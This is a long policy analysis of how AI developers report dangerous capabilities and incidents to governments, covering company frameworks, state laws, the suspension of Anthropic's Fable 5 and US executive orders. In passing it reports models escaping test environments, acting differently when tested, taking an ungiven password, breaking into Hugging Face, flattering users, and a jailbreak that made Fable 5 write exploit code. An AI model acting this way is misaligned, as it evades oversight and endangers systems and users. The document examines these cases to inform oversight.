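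Near misses are valuable for learning because they are so common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The hospital figures include only incidents that staff chose to report, and nobody has shown that AI follows the same pattern. But most of the episodes that AI companies were investigating in September 2026 had also caused no known harm, so a duty to report only incidents that cause serious injury would probably miss most of the available lessons.

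Industries that collect reports of near misses usually do so voluntarily. People most often recommend the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model for AI. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, gave the job of running the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

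The railways tried to copy this system. Although the reports again went in confidence to NASA rather than to the regulator, only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the scheme ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and because the industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes.

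The small number of leading developers also makes confidentiality harder. Thousands of pilots could have sent an aviation safety report that has no name on it, but only perhaps half a dozen companies could have sent a report about a frontier model. Kolt and colleagues note that readers might identify a developer from the tests described in its report. They propose removing developers' names from the versions that rivals and outside experts see, but letting trusted officials know who sent each report.

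Reports in aviation also come from many kinds of people. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes, for groups that include pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA's systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. A law that relies only on reports from AI developers would miss harms that a hospital or a customer sees first.

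### Lawsuits and trivial notices

Companies have reason to dislike reporting because someone may use their reports against them in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised this objection in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), an article about a national database of AI incidents proposed by the Future Society, a nonprofit. The society's director of US AI governance replied that reporting reduces legal risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and one that reported incidents, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements has documents to prove it.

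This is a good answer for a company that fixes what it reports, but if a company reports a danger and then does nothing, the report proves that it knew. The law arguably should work this way, but it gives companies a reason to avoid looking for dangers. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, and Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. Fear of litigation can also be strong in medicine, where 72% of doctors in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

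Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their participation in the reporting system. If it covers only the report, victims can still sue over the event using other evidence, but if it also covers the event, a developer could report a disaster to avoid paying for it.

Thierer also warned that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, hypothesise that reports of AI risks and incidents are likely to exceed what supervisors can handle. Vague rules increase the number of reports, because companies that are unsure whether they must report will often do so to be safe. O'Brien and colleagues cite the example of the CyberTipline, the US service for reports of child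 sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives.

Based on the researchers' staffing estimate, an office that handled 1,000 reports a year with 15 people would need about 300 people to handle 20,000. The number of reports could plausibly reach 20,000 if every episode in the companies' investigations counted as a reportable incident. The comparison is rough, since many incident reports would take less work than a report of a new capability.

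The usual reply is to set different rules for different levels of severity. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* would also let the public report incidents. The Future Society would require reports of incidents including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but keep reports of near misses voluntary. Thierer also wanted to focus on critical incidents, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and letting the agency widen it as reports come in.

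A narrow list can miss harms that look insignificant one at a time and become serious only in aggregate. Sidhu and colleagues report that this is one reason some researchers want every incident to be reportable. Companies can also dispute what a list covers. When a US road safety agency was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, car manufacturers denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the problems the agency had identified.

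Even a precise rule can leave a gap. Some US states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The wording of California's AI law came into dispute in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

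### What reached the law

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since introduced a similar requirement.

California and New York adopted the idea of a short compulsory list, and their laws share four categories of critical safety incident. These categories exclude near misses, except for certain deception by a model. Wei and Heim recommend reporting severe incidents in stages, and the EU AI Act allows a company to send an incomplete first report and add the details later. California also created a channel for reports from the public.

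California partly adopted the proposed confidentiality by exempting reports from public records requests. The proposal to separate the body that receives reports from the regulator did not become a general rule. New York's recipient is part of its financial regulator, and the EU's AI Office both receives reports and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Kolt and colleagues proposed that rival developers exchange reports, but California's law does not include other companies among those to whom officials may forward a report.

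The clearinghouse for capabilities has no close equivalent in these laws. The model in the hypothetical case harmed and deceived no one, so its eleven discoveries would not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, or as a serious incident in the EU. If the developer were using the model in-house, the discoveries might appear in its next quarterly summary for New York's regulator. By then, the hospitals could have been running the flawed program for nearly three months after the developer learned how to break it.

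## What companies promised voluntarily

The new laws seldom require developers to tell a government promptly about a new capability, so early warnings depend mostly on what companies have promised and what they choose to do. Companies have made such promises since 2023, first jointly and then in their own safety frameworks.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The commitments did not specify how dangerous a capability had to be before a company reported it, which agency should receive the report, or how soon, so a company could tell the government nothing and still claim to be working towards sharing information.

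At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which left each company to decide when to share them.

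Anthropic has published an account, last updated in July 2026, of how it meets the Seoul commitments and similar commitments. Under information sharing, the account lists the company's membership of an industry forum, its work with academics and other experts, and independent testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing lets officials see directly what a model can do, which is arguably better than a written notice from the developer. But nothing on the list commits Anthropic to submit every model for testing, to do so by a certain date, or to tell either body what its own testers have found.

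By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. METR also lists nine elements common to the frameworks, but notifying a government, for example when a model crosses a threshold, is not one of them. The closest element is accountability, which covers internal and external oversight.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic used to have the clearest promise of any leading developer to notify the government. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the ordinary standard and ASL-3 as a stricter one for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant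 U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. That wording appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of a regular assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks.

The promise had a clear trigger and firm wording, but it set no deadline and did not specify what the notice should contain. One line giving the model's safety level would have satisfied it. The trigger also became less informative over time. Once all of a company's best models need ASL-3 protections, every new one prompts the same notice, and officials learn little from the later ones.

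The governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer included a notice to any government when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, does not include one either. Anthropic uses the term "governance notification" for a notice to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

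Anthropic promises to record differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0 describes a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for a summary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a long review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, discusses the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, the end of the higher safety levels and the weaker security goals. It does not mention the promise to notify the government. If two specialists comparing the versions left out this change, few officials are likely to have noticed it.

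Anthropic does not explain this change in the policy. It may have made the change because it stopped defining safety levels for future models, which left little for the old trigger to refer to. Another possible reason is that California's law had taken effect the month before. Anthropic now deals with legal duties in separate documents, including a December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework that covers its response to safety incidents, among other topics. The second explanation is only partly convincing, because a duty to report incidents does not replace a promise to report what a model can do.

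Williams and Freund explain a more general argument for the rewrite, which may also be relevant here. The old policy attached very costly safeguards to its thresholds, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Sending a notice costs almost nothing by comparison, but if officials might respond by restricting the model, a company has the same reason to avoid a finding it would have to report.

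In place of the old system, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. This is useful to governments, but they would learn of the risks no earlier than the public. The 30-day rule also covers only two kinds of risk, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, so a sudden improvement in hacking would not trigger it.

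Anthropic may also remove sensitive details from the published reports. It promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees and, in some cases, to outside reviewers, but makes no such promise to any government body. Under one of its plans for dangerous capabilities, if a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. It could do so without telling them which model prompted the advice.

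In a policy proposal, Anthropic recommends that developers report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur. This fits its explanation for the rewrite, that some precautions make sense only if competitors take them too. That argument is much stronger for expensive security measures than for a letter to an agency, because a letter would hardly slow a company down.

### Google's and Meta's conditions

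Google has retained its promise, but with several conditions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, defines critical capability levels as thresholds above which a model could enable severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google "aims to" share information with government authorities if it assesses that a model has reached one of these levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but only where sharing would help to make frontier AI safer.

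The word "unmitigated" excludes most of the cases in which a warning would be useful. Google does not plan to release a model that has reached a critical level until it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so a model on public sale should prompt a notice only if its safeguards fail or Google has misjudged them. A model that only Google's staff can use might not prompt one either. If it could carry out serious cyberattacks but its weights were well protected, Google could reasonably regard the risk as mitigated and tell nobody, although officials would have the most time to prepare if they heard at that point.

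Google could also discover a dangerous capability late, because its framework guarantees a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new model's first release outside the company, but not when staff start to use it. In April 2026 Google added a lower set of thresholds for significant but less severe risks. It also has "alert thresholds", meant to show that a model may soon reach a critical level. Neither prompts a notice, though reaching an alert threshold would be a good time to give one.

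Google is more specific about what it might send: the model characteristics relevant to the risk, the design and results of its tests, and its plans for reducing the danger. An agency could do far more with this information than with the safety level Anthropic once promised, provided Google did not withhold the useful parts to protect confidentiality and trade secrets.

Meta has moved in the opposite direction to Anthropic. In November 2025, the institute found no promise by Meta to notify a government. In the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to regularly assess whether its internal use of frontier models could lead to a catastrophe, and to give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate". The summary would draw on monitoring and tests designed for internal use. California's law contains a similar duty, so the promise may add little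 there, but Meta's wording could also cover federal or foreign authorities.

In its framework, Meta promises "expedited updates" if it identifies an unprecedentedly rapid increase in dangerous capabilities. Among the current frameworks of Anthropic, Google and Meta, this comes closest to a promise of early warning, and it applies whether or not the risk has been mitigated. The promise appears in the passage on reports to authorities, but Meta does not specify who will receive the updates or how quickly. It would not cover a steady increase, even one that took a model past a dangerous threshold. Meta promises only to report critical incidents "as appropriate", without naming a recipient.

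### The Future of Life Institute's findings

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on dozens of indicators, one of which covers incident reporting and notices to governments. The institute's researchers collected public documents on the companies and sent them a survey, gathering evidence until 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas.

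As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It found that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to notify a government about a dangerous capability, and it listed "No information found" for the other three. Companies might have had private arrangements with agencies, but outsiders could not have held them to those arrangements.

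The same researchers found a lot of material written for the public. OpenAI had published eight reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and October 2025, covering threats such as foreign influence campaigns and state-backed hackers. Anthropic and Google had published similar work. These reports describe real incidents in detail, but the companies choose which cases to include and when to publish. The reports also mostly concern what users did with the models, so a government would learn little from them about incidents such as a model escaping from a test environment.

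OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey response that it had incident plans with thresholds for escalation, staff on call, and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide. It had used that ability after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The passages the institute quotes are about fixing problems and coordinating teams inside the company, and do not mention notifying a government.

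The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai describe Chinese law. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, but the institute notes that these rules are not directly aimed at catastrophic risks. They show that a government can require AI companies to report to it, but officials cannot learn from a report about a banned image whether a model can design a virus.

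By July 2026 OpenAI had still not satisfied the Future of Life Institute, which recommended that the company make its thresholds measurable and commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one. The institute credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and Meta with a more detailed framework.

The grades are weak evidence about notification because the experts graded whole areas, and this indicator is one of ten under information sharing. Another is whether companies publish the hidden instructions they give their chatbots. Anthropic received the highest grade for information sharing, a B+, although it had dropped its promise in February. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−.

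Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Mistral, one of the four, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. These are good reasons for caution about the grades, but they matter less for the November entries on notification, which mostly quote documents that anyone can check.

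The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Pausing is far more expensive than notifying a government, so this does not prove that companies under pressure would also abandon a promise to notify. But a company can change either kind of promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

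### Sharing with rivals and a contact line in China

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a more specific agreement to share information with one another. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

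Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report similar subjects to both governments and rivals, but the agreement only covers sharing with rivals. A member could warn its competitors about a dangerous capability without any government official hearing of it. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in detail, and found no public evidence that xAI shares such information with other companies. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to extend its sharing to a wider range of outside organisations.

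Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described the most direct link to a government. In its survey response, it said it had a "24-hour communication protocol" and points of contact with relevant agencies for particular kinds of risk, such as biology and cybersecurity. It also said it had a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, had run at least one full emergency drill in the past year, and could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

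"24-hour" could mean that Z.ai must contact an agency within a day or that somebody is always available to take the call. The Future of Life Institute does not explain which, and its description rests on Z.ai's own answers. Z.ai also has no published safety framework, so outsiders cannot tell what would make it use the line. Even so, a company that already knows whom to call has solved a practical problem that the American frameworks leave open, since "appropriate government authorities" does not tell an engineer whom to contact in an emergency.

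| Company | What would prompt a notice | Wording | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A model needs more than ASL-2 protections | "Will notify" | A US government entity | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could replace rare weapons experts (policy advice only) | Will share recommendations | Policymakers | None |
| Google, April 2026 | A critical capability level and an unmitigated, material risk to the public | "Aims to share" | "Appropriate government authorities" | None |
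| Meta, second version | Regular assessments of internal use | "As appropriate" | "Relevant authorities" | None |
| Meta, second version | An unprecedentedly rapid increase in capabilities | "Will provide" updates | Not specified | "Expedited" |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | The institute found no promise | — | — | — |
| xAI, November 2025 | The institute found no promise | — | — | — |
| Z.ai, November 2025 | Not public | Contact line in place | "Relevant government agencies" | Possibly 24 hours |

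### What Anthropic told officials about Mythos

Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos on 24 February 2026, the same day that version 3.0 of its policy took effect. From then on, the company had no commitment of its own to tell a government about the model, but it still briefed senior US officials before any outside organisation received it. Nextgov reported the briefings but did not say whether they took place in February or shortly before the public announcement on 7 April. A few more weeks' notice would have made a real difference to an agency that had to prepare hospitals or power companies.

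Mythos had found thousands of flaws, and the Future of Life Institute puts the cost of some runs at less than $50. At that price, the number of flaws an attacker could look for would depend much less on money or skilled labour than before.

Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It gave access to its launch partners and to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. This resembles the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, except that Anthropic acted as the coordinator itself and chose the defenders. CISA, which would have led the response under their proposal, initially had no access to Mythos.

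The written promises would have produced less than this. Anthropic's old promise would probably have applied, since the company was already using ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse, but a notice about the safety level could have left out hacking. Google's might not have applied, because keeping a model from the public could count as mitigating the risk. Meta's promise of expedited updates fits best, because cybersecurity is one of the three risk areas in its framework and the improvement was arguably rapid enough to count.

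In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department ordered it temporarily suspended under export controls, citing national security. There is no evidence that the spring briefings led to the order, and Mythos's abilities had been public since April. But other developers saw a company that had warned officials early have a product suspended soon afterwards, which may strengthen the fear of regulation that Orpheus16 considered the main obstacle to disclosure. The suspension could also encourage early disclosure, since a government that first hears about a model at its release has less time to settle its concerns before customers depend on it.

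### OpenAI's announcement about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

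The pause is consistent with the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes. OpenAI uses "Critical" for capabilities that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent". A model with such capabilities needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A month earlier, the institute had advised that reaching such a threshold should also trigger a notice to the authorities.

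OpenAI announced Astra publicly, which informed every government but also rivals and potential attackers. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes no separate notice to officials. OpenAI may have given one privately, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or officials may have learned of the model through the voluntary early access that a June executive order had called for. No agency can overlook a public announcement or keep it to itself. But to judge the danger, a government would also need to know the test results and any unfixed weaknesses, which OpenAI could not safely publish.

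Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law, which the company had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing, and meet stricter security requirements. Such monitoring would reveal more incidents, but a test showing that a model could break into computer systems would still not count as one.

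## Early government access to models in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that let the US government require AI developers to tell it about the models they were training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since June 2026, developers have been able to volunteer new models for government testing before release. Within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI both learned that officials could restrict their models even though the testing was voluntary.

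### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110 mostly instructed federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying primarily to the government. But one section placed duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The section covered anyone training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

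These developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover subjects such as help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication.

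The order required this information "on an ongoing basis" without setting a deadline. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, which would also cover training planned for the next six months. It had not finalised that rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Planned training is the earliest reasonable trigger for notification. The hypothetical developer in the earlier timeline would have had to tell the government about its model before training began in January, even if it never released the model. But the order did not cover incidents or give the Commerce Department power to stop a release.

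### Thirty days' access

Developers continued to work with the government voluntarily. Anthropic had cooperated with federal testers for nearly two years by mid-2026, and in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject in late May. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

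The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

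The 30 days are a maximum, so one day would also satisfy the text. The period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. Mythos went to partners on 7 April, so the window could have opened no earlier than 8 March, twelve days after internal use began. If a developer kept a model in-house for six months before sharing it with partners, the government could wait five months for access. If the developer never planned to share the model, the window would never open. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

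The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a clearinghouse for information about what models can do, whereas the Treasury's deals with the flaws themselves. Officials could therefore receive, for example, reports of eleven flaws in a file-transfer program without learning that a new model had found them all in a weekend.

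The order does not require developers to report incidents or test results, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the right structure but should have made it compulsory. An article in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have done so without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an existing statute.

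### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent a total of thousands of hours helping to test Fable's safeguards.

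That same week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

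A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique made the model identify several software flaws and write code to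 exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including small and older ones, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, but outsiders can easily repeat its comparison with other models, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. Officials may also have had other reasons to act, one of which Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and that officials suspected one, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. The NSA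 was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to issue the order but was not their main reason for it.

Officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI had tested it. Anthropic also made new commitments to give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to "notify appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

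This partly makes up for the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. It covers safeguard failures and misuse by customers, but would not require the company to report a dangerous capability that its own testers found. It sets no deadline and lets Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are significant. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, so it might not have reported the one jailbreak that officials treated as an emergency.

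### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer.

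OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who can use it early, and chooses when the public gets it. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but a competitor had just lost its two best products in one evening. The left-leaning think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the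 action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to one person having this power without a statute, published rules or court review.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. Its author, Dean Ball, had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval, and predicted that officials would refuse every request until a standard existed. Officials instead cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, but they did so without publishing a standard, so the next developer could learn little from either decision.

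The government says that the scheme is voluntary, as the order states, and that the export controls were a last resort against a particular danger. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an administration official who said they did not regard other models as threats to national security, which would make June 12 an exception. The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later weakens this argument, as does Lutnick's description of the work with Anthropic as being to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

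The word "licensing" is literally correct for Anthropic's two models, because the letter required government permission for exports and treated use by any foreigner as an export. The letter probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department has often done this for sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide whether the letter was lawful. The order's scheme is formally voluntary for other developers, but they have good reason to think refusing would be risky.

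The framework's criteria are still secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with leading companies at the White House, but did not publish it. In September, a group of organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's institute could lose the early access it had to Fable 5. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

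### Testing a model and hearing what its developer found

Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government what they knew, while the 2026 order invites them to provide a model so that officials can test it themselves. With access, an agency can run tests that the company would not think of or could not know about. For example, the NSA can test a model against secret methods of attack.

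Testers who have a month with a model, however, have to guess where to look for problems. The developer may have used it for half a year and know that it once took a password nobody had given it, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Testers don't get this information from a copy of the model. They can also miss flaws despite extensive testing. Official and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, yet Amazon found a new way round them within three days of the launch. The finding may have been minor, but the government learned of it from a phone call about another subject.

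Access and reports therefore work best together. Officials could use a developer's test results to decide where to start, then run their own tests to see whether the company had left something out. A report can also come much earlier than access, since a company can describe a model that is still in training and too sensitive to copy to a government computer. For incidents, a report is usually the only option, because the important evidence is in the developer's logs.

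### Restrictions and candour

Developers already had reason to fear that officials would respond to a report by delaying the model. Even a short delay is expensive, Ball explains, because a company earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and prices fall. When the criteria are secret, the company also cannot tell which result would cause a delay, so it is safest to say as little as possible about anything ambiguous. In a voluntary scheme, it can legally do this by not asking whether its model qualifies.

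The events of June support this argument only in part. Officials suspended Anthropic's models because of something another company told them, and Anthropic might have done better if it had described the jailbreak to them first, along with its evidence that weaker models could do the same. OpenAI's case fits the argument more closely, because the company showed the government a model and then had to limit its release. Yet in August OpenAI publicly announced that Astra had reached a critical threshold for hacking, so the restrictions on GPT-5.6 had evidently not discouraged it from disclosing risks. After its suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the government more, which suggests that restrictions can also lead developers to share information.

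But outsiders were using both companies' models or soon would be. A developer that says nothing about such a model runs the risk that someone like Jassy may call the White House. When only the developer's staff can use a model, the developer has little reason to notify the government that would offset its fear of a restriction.

The suspension may also discourage outsiders from reporting. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked the company had "snitched". Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its own staff also lost access to the models because of its report. A smaller customer that found a flaw might well tell only the developer.

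Published criteria would reduce the problem, because a company could see that most of its findings would not lead to a restriction. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. If the government had accepted such a scale before June, the two sides could have argued about a score instead of whether the danger was real.

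### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass humans. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

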